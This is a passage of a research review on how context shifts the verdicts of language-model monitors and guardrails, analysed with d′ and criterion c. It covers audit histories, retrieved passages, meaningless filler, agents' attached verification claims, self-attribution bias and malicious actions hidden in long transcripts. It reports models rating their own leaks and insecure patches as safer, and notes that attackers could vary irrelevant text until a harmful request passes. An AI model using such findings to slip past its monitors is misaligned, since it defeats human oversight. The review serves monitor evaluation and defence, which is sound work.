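| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

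The criterion moved towards flagging less in all 15 combinations, and the change remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 13. The change in d′ remained significant in none. But the standard error for d′ was exactly twice that for c, because the correct and faulty solutions were independent samples. The estimated change in d′ was also positive in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the first row of the table, d′ rises by more than c because almost all the change is in the false alarms. An earlier audit that made correct solutions look better and left faulty ones alone would produce the same numbers. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the monitor lost sensitivity, but it can't exclude a small gain.

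The researchers also tested the two Qwen models with reasoning turned on, using one wording, and the evidence there is cleaner. Both models became much better auditors, with false-alarm rates of about 6%. The earlier audit still removed a similar proportion of the false alarms, 17% to 20%. The criterion rose by 0.09 and 0.06, while d′ changed by less than 0.01 in both models, and the confidence intervals rule out a fall in d′ of more than 0.08.

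A push towards leniency helps a monitor that often flags faults that aren't there, as Ministral did, but would harm one that already misses too much. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and judged 41 simply wrong. In one, the model's output described a calculation as correct and then criticised its "unit isolation". The average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate rose in all 15 combinations, though only six of the increases remained statistically significant after correction. The average did not rise detectably with reasoning on.

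The result also depends on which models the researchers kept. They tested five, but before looking at the main question they dropped two Gemma models whose false-alarm rates didn't respond to instructions to be lenient or strict. In one of these, Gemma-4-31B, the earlier audit raised the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.8). The leniency finding therefore covers only models that respond to framing, and a developer can't assume that an untested monitor would shift in the same direction.

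No single part of the exchange accounted for the effect. In the Qwen models, false alarms fell further when the exchange contained a real repair of a real fault than when the model only restated its audit. In Ministral, the repair had no detectable additional effect, and an audit that reported an error produced most of the reduction.

### A repair that is only announced

In another part of the study, the model saw no earlier exchange, only one extra sentence about what would happen next. In one version of that sentence, the model would get its audit back and have to produce the corrected solution. In others, a different model would make the correction, or the correction would depend on whether the audit found an error.

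Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that these announcements lowered d′ in the two Qwen models, where all 13 changes in d′ that survived correction were decreases. The only other change that survived correction, in Ministral, was an increase. Oddly, having done a repair moves the criterion while expecting one lowers sensitivity, and the study does not explain why.

Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about three percentage points higher when it had to repair only the solutions it flagged than when it had to repair every solution. This contradicts the guess that a model avoids reporting errors when a report means more work.

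Adding a line about what happens to flagged items could reduce what the monitor can detect. A developer who adds one would need to measure both error rates again, even if it looks like a harmless detail of how one model connects to another.

### Being told how common harm is

A statement about the base rate, the share of items that are harmful, ought to be the purest case of a moved criterion. By Bayes' theorem, an ideal observer who sees an item and knows that a share p of all items are harmful should reach these log-odds of harm:

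log-odds after seeing the item = log-likelihood ratio of the item + ln(p/(1 − p))

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the item's features are in harmful work than in benign work, and it depends on the item alone. The last term depends only on the base rate p, so a change in p adds the same amount to every item's log-odds and does not change their order. If p rises from 20% to 80%, that amount is ln 4 − ln(1/4) = ln 16, or 2.77 nats (units of natural logarithm).

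*Represented but misread* tested this by asking models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and the score was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The test covered six base models, trained only to predict text, and the six assistants made from them by further training.

Raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and the average change over all 72 was 1.19. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates, so a change in the criterion could not be detected.

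The shifts were far from the ideal size, some too small and others too large. Base models moved their log-odds by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. Five of the six assistants overshot, with shifts of 3.67 to 10.93 nats, and the sixth moved by 1.21. Word order also affected the size of the shift. The assistant version of Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 nats when the sentence named the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it named the human share first. Developers who want a stricter monitor can predict what a lower numerical threshold will do on their calibration data much better than they can predict what a sentence about base rates will do.

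Sensitivity (d′) varied slightly. The confidence interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about four. The changes averaged 0.14 and had no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to give a fair test, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

This is decent evidence that stated base rates mainly move the criterion, but weak evidence that they leave sensitivity intact. The models were already bad at the task. Their d′ was mostly within 0.5 of zero, and some rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, so they had little sensitivity to lose. In the assistants, the shift also varied a good deal from text to text, which could reduce sensitivity in a model that would otherwise discriminate well.

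### A history of verdicts

Passing many items through one conversation is a cheap way to run a monitor. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects the verdicts, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy, so a "no" was equivalent to a flag. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

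In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer over ten runs differed from its most common answer without any history. Random sampling would produce some of these flips even between two sets of runs without history. On average, five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where the model had been undecided as on items where it had been certain.

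A uniform shift in the criterion could produce that last result even if undecided items are no more suggestible than others, because it changes the most verdicts close to the threshold. Suppose a history raises every item's internal score by 0.3 standard deviations. The model would then approve an item 62% of the time if it had approved it 50% of the time before, but an item with a 98% approval rate would rise only to 99%.

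Temkit describes the overall effect as a pull towards "no", strongest after a mostly negative history. This seems to contradict the audit-repair study, where an earlier audit led to fewer flags. Mazaheri and Mazaheri present it as a contradiction and tested it by giving models an earlier audit of a solution that was faulty. If verdicts drift towards earlier verdicts, an audit that reports an error should increase false alarms. In Ministral, such an audit instead cut false alarms by a further 4 to 6 points with all five wordings.

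The results for the two Qwen models may be consistent with the drift that Temkit describes. In their ordinary exchanges, 88% and 86% of the earlier audits had ended in "correct", so a tendency to repeat earlier verdicts would also have made them more lenient. The experiment with faulty solutions is weak evidence about Qwen3.6-27B, because 37 of its 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring the solution correct. Only Ministral's results clearly go against the drift.

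Even that conflict may come from a sign error. Temkit defines the bias score as the change in the share of "no" answers after a negative or balanced history, and as the change in the share of "yes" answers after a positive one. The reported averages are −0.11 after negative histories, −0.10 after balanced ones and +0.05 after positive ones. By that definition, "no" became less common after negative and balanced histories and "yes" became more common after positive ones, so every kind of history made the models more lenient. In a separate measurement on the code questions, both positive and negative histories also raised the probability of "yes", which without any history was 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B.

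If the definition is right and the description is wrong, earlier judgments tended to produce fewer flags in both studies, even when those judgments were negative. One possible reason is that a few earlier cases make an extreme judge less extreme. Ministral had flagged 69% of correct solutions, and GPT-4.1 Nano had rejected most of the code, although a third of it was meant to be plainly good. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the results for the Qwen models, whose false-alarm rates were moderate.

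The studies agree that earlier judgments matter more than the mere presence of earlier text. When Temkit replaced a balanced history with trivia questions, the shift on the code questions shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 in Llama.

Temkit did not compute d′, and d′ can't be calculated from the averages. The averages do support judging each important item in a fresh conversation as a practical remedy. This costs more, but it keeps the monitor in the conditions under which its developers set the threshold.

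### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A guardrail, a monitor that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs, may then read the documents along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the added documents change the guardrail's verdict. It tested three versions of Llama Guard, a family of models trained for this kind of screening, and two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

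In one study, researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. The passages flipped an average of 10.9% of guardrails' verdicts on the questions, with a range from 3% to 24%. When the guardrails judged chatbots' replies instead, the average was 8.4%. A single passage produced most of the effect, and passages chosen at random also caused flips.

A flip rate shows that context matters, but nothing about which kind of error it causes. Suppose a monitor flags 84 of 100 harmful items and 16 of 100 benign ones, and added text then flips ten verdicts in each class. The result depends entirely on which way they flip:

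| Verdicts that flip | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 harmful and 10 benign items change to "safe" | 74% | 6% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 10 harmful items change to "safe" and 10 benign items to "harmful" | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 |
| In each class, 5 items change to "safe" and 5 to "harmful" | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

The flip rate is 10% in each of the last three rows. The second and third rows also have the same number of flips for the worse among harmful items, so we need the benign items to tell whether the monitor became lenient or became worse at discriminating.

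She and colleagues also tested 1,569 benign questions from collections designed to look harmful. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, and 33% of these flips were for the worse, compared with 72% on harmful questions. A flip for the worse goes towards "harmful" on a benign question and towards "safe" on a harmful one, so about two-thirds of the flips on benign questions and 72% of those on harmful questions went towards "safe". That resembles the second row of the table. The researchers suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with safety, or that they default to "safe" when the context gets complicated.

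Some guardrails may have lost sensitivity even if the averages don't show it. Llama Guard 4 had the most flips on harmful questions (24%, nearly all from right to wrong) and the fewest on benign ones. The passages may have made harmful questions look safer without affecting benign ones, which would lower d′. Or perhaps the scores for both shifted equally, but few benign questions were close enough to the threshold for their verdicts to change. The flip rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the study doesn't report d′.

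For guardrails that judge replies, a sample that the researchers labelled by hand points more clearly to a loss of sensitivity. Of its 200 flips, 107 went to "safe" and 93 to "harmful", and 127 of the 200 replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. A flip to "safe" either creates a miss or removes a false alarm, and a flip to "harmful" creates either a hit or a false alarm, so these totals imply 34 more new misses than new hits and 20 more new false alarms than removed ones.

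If misses and false alarms both rise, d′ falls, wherever the threshold is. The increase in false alarms is small enough to be due to chance, and the sample included equal numbers of flips from each guardrail, regardless of how often each one flipped. Still, leniency alone is hard to reconcile with flips that split almost evenly between the two directions.

The obvious remedies helped only a little. Telling the five guardrails to ignore retrieved passages made three of them flip their verdicts less often when judging questions, but in four it raised the share of flips that were for the worse. Having gpt-oss-120B reason more cut its flip rate by about half a percentage point on questions and 1.5 points on replies.

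### Text that means nothing

Some of these flips may be unrelated to the content of the added text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, built from random letters, before ordinary test questions. They tested eight models on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The models weren't acting as monitors, but the experiment isolates the effect of irrelevant text on their answers.

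Average accuracy usually changed little, by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. The researchers estimated how often each model answered each question correctly, with and without the invented words, and averaged the size of the change regardless of its direction. After they subtracted the change expected from random sampling, the average was 1.4 to 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and as much as 13.6 points for another model. A minority of questions accounted for most of this change. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 53 points on the tenth of questions that were most affected, while it rose on others.

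The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models was zero on the main benchmark. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would improve. A uniform bias would not produce this pattern. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports a similar balance for 26 models on statistics questions, where adding neutral context changed the number of correct answers by amounts centred near zero.

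Average accuracy hardly fell in most of these tests, although adding fresh noise to a judge who is usually right should spoil more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones. This is probably because the bare question already affects the model in arbitrary ways, and the invented words replace those effects with other arbitrary ones. For a monitor, this would correspond to the last row of the flip table, where verdicts change in both directions but d′ and c stay the same.

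Even ten tokens of invented words had some effect on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it. Averaging several scores of the same item, each with different irrelevant text, might reduce it further, but it would take more compute.

A monitor could therefore have the same d′ on a test set in both contexts and still pass some harmful items in one context that it flags in the other. This matters most when an attacker can retry. If irrelevant words in front of a request change its score unpredictably, the attacker can vary them until one version gets through.

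## Explanations and authorship attached to the work under review

The work a monitor reviews often comes with information about it. An agent may attach an explanation of how it checked its answer, and a file name or the layout of a conversation may show who produced the work. Unlike made-up words or a verdict on another item, this information is about the item under review, so a monitor has some reason to use it.

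### An account of the checking

*Beyond Accuracy* tested whether such accounts make a monitor more likely to accept flawed work or to reject sound work. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks built from Yelp reviews. In each task, a user listed several criteria, and the researchers prepared two recommendations, one for a restaurant that met every criterion and one for a restaurant that failed exactly one. The model had to accept or reject the recommendation it was shown. Rejecting a flawed recommendation counted as a hit, and rejecting a sound one counted as a false alarm.

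In one task, the user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville for a modest budget, with good food and service. The model receives four candidates with their price tiers and seven review excerpts, including a complaint about an $80 "substandard meal for two". The sound version recommends Le Sel, in price tier 2 of 4. The flawed version recommends Chateau West, in tier 3, which breaks the budget criterion.

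The recommendation came either alone or with one of three accounts, which the study calls procedural traces. The concise account had four steps and ended by selecting the best match. The detailed one had seven, including a separate step for each criterion reporting that the restaurant satisfied it. The longest added an eighth step, a claim to have re-examined the criterion that the flawed restaurant breaks, so this claim was false for flawed recommendations. The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt carried a label naming its restaurant. Without the labels, a model could not match any of the seven excerpts to a candidate restaurant.

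Each model judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. The table pools the five models and covers the excerpts without labels.

| Account attached | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

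Each step up in the detail of the explanations multiplied the models' odds of rejecting a sound recommendation by 1.44 (confidence interval 1.28 to 1.63). The explanations did not make the models more likely to accept flawed recommendations. When the models rejected a flawed recommendation, they correctly named the criterion the restaurant failed about 98% of the time, with or without an explanation. The researchers conclude that the explanations shifted the decision threshold towards rejection and did not change sensitivity.

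They also argue that the models reacted to the claims of verification rather than to length, partly because false alarms stopped rising at the last level. This is weak evidence, since the longest account was only one step longer than the one before it. A filler account of equal length, like the filler exchange in the audit-repair study, would have tested this better.

The models differed a great deal. This table gives false-alarm rates without any account and with the longest one.

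| Monitor | Excerpts without labels | Excerpts with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear trend |

The study treats the two Opus models as robust. Their increases were not statistically significant, but with only 19 tasks the confidence intervals are wide. Without labels, the intervals include a trend as steep as Gemma's.

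### Whether sensitivity held

The stable d′ in the pooled results is less informative than it looks. In the last two rows the models rejected every flawed recommendation, so d′ there depends on the correction for extreme rates. Pooling also hides how each model changed.

The study's figures for single models allow a check. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c gives

d′ = −2 [c + z(false-alarm rate)]

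For Qwen without labels, c went from −1.29 to −2.05 while false alarms rose from 58% to 96%, so d′ fell from 2.2 to between 0.6 and 0.7. Gemma's d′ rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. By the researchers' own measures, d′ collapsed in Qwen, the model that the accounts affected most, although they write that it did not collapse.

That fall is no more trustworthy than the pooled stability. The same figures imply that Qwen rejected all 57 flawed recommendations both with and without the account. To keep d′ at 2.2 with false alarms at 96%, its true hit rate would have to rise to about 99.995%, and 57 judgments are too few to distinguish that from 99%. The account may have made all the recommendations look more suspicious, or only the sound ones. Raising the threshold for rejection would restore the original performance only in the first case, and accept and reject verdicts can't show which case holds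 when every flawed recommendation is rejected.

The models also gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each verdict. Combining verdict and confidence would give a graded score and an ROC curve for each kind of account. This might work for Gemma, whose mean confidence was 75.6 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. Qwen's means were 94.4 and 94.9, so its confidence barely differed between these errors and correct verdicts. Someone sorting alarms would also want to compare confidence in wrong and right rejections, because accepted recommendations raise no alarm.

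### Labelling the evidence

Naming the restaurant on each excerpt reduced false alarms in every model and multiplied the odds of a wrong rejection by 0.34 overall. *Beyond Accuracy* describes this as moving the criterion back towards neutral. But labels should raise sensitivity, because they link each review to its restaurant, which the model needs to tell sound recommendations from flawed ones and which a new threshold could not supply. By the formula above, with the longest account attached, labels raised d′ from about 0.7 to 2.0 for Qwen and from 2.2 to 2.9 for Gemma, although the ceiling on hits also affects these numbers.

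The researchers also classified the models' stated reasons for all 934 false alarms. Without labels, the models said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described in about 60% of the 592 false alarms. With labels, they gave this reason in none of the 342. The researchers attribute this 60% to an interface problem that one label eliminates.

The benefit looks smaller in the counts, where total false alarms fell by 42%, not 60%, and rejections for lack of positive proof rose from about 60 to about 170. The models probably rejected some of the recommendations they had earlier rejected for unclear evidence again, but gave a different reason. A model's stated reason is therefore a poor guide to how many verdicts will change when developers remove that reason.

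If a developer's agents start attaching reports of their checks, an existing threshold will probably produce more false alarms, though how many more depends on the monitor. In this experiment, if half of 1,000 items were flawed, the detailed account would prevent about 7 misses and add about 105 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Removing the account before review avoids the problem, as long as the monitor can see the evidence directly.

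### Errors that do not show on the page

In the restaurant tasks, the model's input always included the information that exposed the error. In other settings, a monitor may have to notice what an account leaves out, or know a fact that isn't in the text.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, studied the second case. Their judges saw answers to factual questions, with or without the reasoning behind them, and replied "certain" if sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The study reports errors as shares of all answers. The table converts these to hit and false-alarm rates, counting "uncertain" as a flag, and shows each rate first without the reasoning, then with it.

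| Judge | Source of the answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% | 2.6 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% | 2.5 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 1.5 |

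When shown reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more suspicious, as the monitors in the restaurant study had. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, and Tu and colleagues cite gains like this as evidence that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors. But d′, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, fell slightly. Accuracy rose because 77% of the answers were wrong, so flagging more of them raises accuracy even if the judge discriminates no better.

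Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, had a worse effect, apparently because it was plausible enough to make wrong answers look right. Claude missed most of the wrong answers it had previously caught and also flagged more of the right ones. Both kinds of error rose, so Claude lost sensitivity. GPT-4o's false alarms fell a little, but its hits fell from 83% to 13%, far more than a change of threshold could explain.

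GPT-4o was persuaded partly by how smoothly the reasoning read. When the researchers put four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered it only to 39%.

These judges are no longer the strongest available, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so a current monitor that reasons before answering might do better. The experiment still shows that the result from the restaurant tasks does not extend to errors that a monitor cannot see.

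Missing steps are also hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had models look for flaws in chains of reasoning. The models caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, while false alarms on clean chains stayed at 20%. d′ therefore rose from 0.3 to 1.6, so the wording of a monitor's instructions can change its sensitivity as well as its criterion. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, the models caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the clean chains, which gave a lower d′ of 1.3.

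### An action judged in the conversation that produced it

Coding agents often review their own work. Asking the same model a follow-up question is simple and takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more lenient when they review their own work this way, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

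The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user presented it in a fresh conversation. In the second format, the model rated an action from its own previous turn. In the third, the model produced an action and rated it in the same turn.

The clearest results come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own patches, and a low rating counted as a flag. In a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn.

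If the ratings were normally distributed with equal spreads, these areas would correspond to d′ values of 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. If developers reset the threshold in each context to flag 2.3% of working patches, it would catch about 90% of failing ones in a fresh conversation but only about 39% in the same turn. Real ratings on a ten-point scale will not follow normal curves closely, but these figures give a rough idea of how much a fall in area from 0.99 to 0.89 can matter.

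Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which moved the two distributions closer together. This may be partly because working patches already rated near 10 had little room to rise. Even so, a developer could not use a threshold to separate good and bad patches that both have the top rating.

Other tasks showed large shifts in ratings but offered less evidence about sensitivity. In one task, the researchers hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, and kept only the patches that followed the instructions. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Because every patch was insecure, the task could measure misses but not false alarms.

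In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Reversals like this were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier paper on the same bias, reports a smaller average effect. After being forced to click a phishing link, models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

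### Why models favour what they have just generated

Neither the format nor the authorship had much effect alone in the coding tasks. A post by the researchers, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, reports that models rating patches in fresh conversations were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. When the researchers inserted another model's patch into the monitor's previous turn, ratings usually rose little or not at all. The large increases came when the patch in that turn was the monitor's own.

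Other models' patches did not benefit from the follow-up question, so the effect cannot be explained by the question merely inviting higher ratings. Blind spots cannot explain it either, because GPT-5 recognised the same faults in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues propose that a model somehow recognises its own output, and that having produced it acts as a commitment that affects the later judgment. They also suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may contribute. They did not identify the mechanism, and giving one of the models more room to reason had no consistent effect.

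There are exceptions. Ratings also became more lenient in a set of computer-use scenarios that the monitors had not generated. In a test with essays from another source, seven of the ten models gave harsher ratings on average when the essay appeared to be their own.

Some earlier evidence that models favour their own work may reflect poor judgment on hard items more than authorship. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, so they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. The judge often still preferred the inferior answer. Poor judgment on hard items accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The patch experiment avoids this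 confound because the same model judges the same patch in each format.

Developers often test monitors on stored examples from other sources, which can miss the bias. Khullar and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for follow-up ratings of another model's patches, against 0.89 to 0.92 for a model's own. But the 0.99 comes from Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches, so the figures differ in which model is the monitor as well as in whether it wrote the patches. The comparison within GPT-5 is better evidence because the monitor stays the same.

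A threshold set on stored examples would let through too many of an agent's own mistakes. Judging the action in a fresh conversation avoids most of this problem, and is also the remedy when the monitor's context contains a history of verdicts.

### Stated authorship and file names

Telling a model who wrote a patch affected its ratings much less than placing the patch in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues found that changing the stated author typically moved the average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

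This seems to conflict with *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its ten judges rated sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a common list, so writing style could not reveal the author. All ten gave higher scores to sets labelled "your own selection" than to sets labelled "another language model", by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. That is only slightly more than half a point on a ten-point scale, so the two studies may have found effects of similar size and described them differently.

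The label raised scores by nearly the same amount regardless of who had actually picked the set, as would be expected if it shifted only the criterion. But the task had no right answers, so the study could not measure sensitivity. The direction of the effect also depended on the question. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

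Labels can also have different effects on different items. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents under six file names, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Most average effects were no more than about 0.2 points out of 10, but some effects on individual documents were larger. Compared with a rival model's name, Claude's name raised Sonnet's score for one document by 0.75 points and lowered its score for another by 0.56.

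Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models and separated the part of the label effect that was the same for every text from the part that varied. The constant part made up about 63% of the variance due to labels for the GPT and Gemini models, but only 18% for Sonnet. In a monitor, a new threshold could correct only the constant part, and the rest would lower sensitivity. The size of either part in judgments of harm is unknown, but developers can remove the file name before the monitor reads the work if the monitor doesn't need it.

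## Long transcripts read in one pass

A coding agent that works for hours can leave a transcript of more than 500,000 tokens. The simplest way to monitor the agent is to give the whole transcript to a language model and ask for one verdict. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) points out that benchmarks for monitors rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, so these benchmarks probably overstate how well monitors work in long sessions.

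Outside monitoring, *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models did worse as the input grew, often unevenly, even on deliberately simple tasks. Some studies of monitors find more misses in long transcripts, while one finds more suspicion of harmless work.

### Dilution, position and distance

A harmful passage of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a longer text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested the effect on 15 trained guardrails, counting a model's strict and loose settings separately. They surrounded harmful and harmless samples with neutral Wikipedia text to reach set total lengths from 250 to 32,000 words. The hit rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest length to the longest, while the share of harmless samples that passed hardly changed.

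Individual guardrails changed in ways that average does not show. The table gives the published rates for four of them at 250 and 32,000 words, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Guardrail | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.9% → 1.8% | 66% → 15% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 15.3% → 4.8% | 88% → 33% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 |
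| GuardReasoner | 18.5% → 10.9% | 88% → 45% | 2.09 → 1.09 | −0.15 → 0.69 |
| PolyGuard | 32.8% → 22.2% | 92% → 50% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 |

All four flagged samples less readily and also lost sensitivity. The neutral text apparently lowered the scores of both harmless and harmful samples, but it lowered those of harmful samples more.

Yes/no verdicts alone would leave some doubt about this, because d′ can change with the threshold when the two distributions have unequal spreads. Results from Qwen3Guard remove that doubt for one model, because it has three verdicts, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and so two thresholds. At 250 words, flagging only "unsafe" gave 57% hits and 3.6% false alarms. At 32,000 words, flagging "controversial" as well gave 33% hits and 4.8% false alarms. The looser threshold on the long text gave fewer hits and more false alarms than the stricter threshold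 on the short text, so the ROC curve for the long text must be lower.

The cause seems to be the attention weights, the proportions in which a model draws on earlier positions to reach its verdict. These weights add up to 1. If each of 100 harmful tokens gets 50 times as much weight as a neutral token, the harmful passage gets 96% of the attention among 200 neutral tokens and 14% among 32,000. In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined, the measured share fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. As it fell, the gap between the models' internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank.

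As a control, the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample. The hit rate then fell from 85% to 68% as the input got longer, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the sample was placed in neutral text. Dilution therefore lowered the hit rate more than length did. But the extra copies also gave the guardrail more evidence, which may have hidden part of the effect of length.

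Chen and colleagues partly reversed the dilution without retraining. They sharpened the attention weights in the heads (units that each compute their own weights) that concentrated most on the harmful passage. The average F1 score of six guardrails rose from 65% to 76%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision stayed between 82% and 83%, so the hit rate must have risen. A lower threshold would normally reduce precision, so the gain was probably in sensitivity.

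The guardrails also caught more harmful passages at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle. For user prompts, the difference grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), however, scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long input and found that safe behaviour varied little with their position. The models in that study were answering the request rather than monitoring someone else's work.

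Some harm is visible only when a reader connects two facts that are far apart in the transcript. A payment may look ordinary even though the user named a different recipient thousands of tokens earlier. A monitor could detect both facts and still miss the harm if it doesn't connect them.

### Dangerous actions in very long sessions

Martin and Roger tested three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on much longer inputs. Their prompt resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. It listed types of harmful behaviour and described legitimate activity that the monitor should not flag. The monitor had to answer "true" or "false".

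One dataset consists of clean transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an openly malicious command added to one of the agent's actions. The other combines clean Claude Code transcripts with transcripts from a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which an agent weakens the security of the system it works on. The harmful actions in the second dataset are subtler.

On the first dataset, all three models caught far fewer of the obvious attacks in a long transcript than in a short one, and none caught them all. On the second, they missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before it.

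Detection was worst when the MonitorBench transcript was in the middle of the harmless work. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without reasoning caught only 5% of the attacks. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but much less. More reasoning usually helped the other models too. However, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when all the harmless work came first, and Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger budget when it had one.

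Martin and Roger tried three other remedies:

- **Repeated checks.** They ran the monitor at several points in the session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks caught more attacks, because some came soon after the dangerous action. Each check also creates another opportunity for a false alarm.
- **Reminders.** They inserted a reminder to look for malicious actions after every tool call. It helped with the obvious attacks, but not with the subtle ones when 300,000 tokens of harmless work lay on each side.
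- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of 65,000 tokens. Training on short attacks inserted into real transcripts greatly improved results on the similar first dataset, but produced no statistically significant gain on the second. Training on simulated company logs, where the model had to find spending that lacked the required approval, helped slightly on the first dataset and made the model worse on the second.

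The researchers considered neither training set good enough for a real monitor. The first set may have mostly taught the model to notice commands that look out of place.

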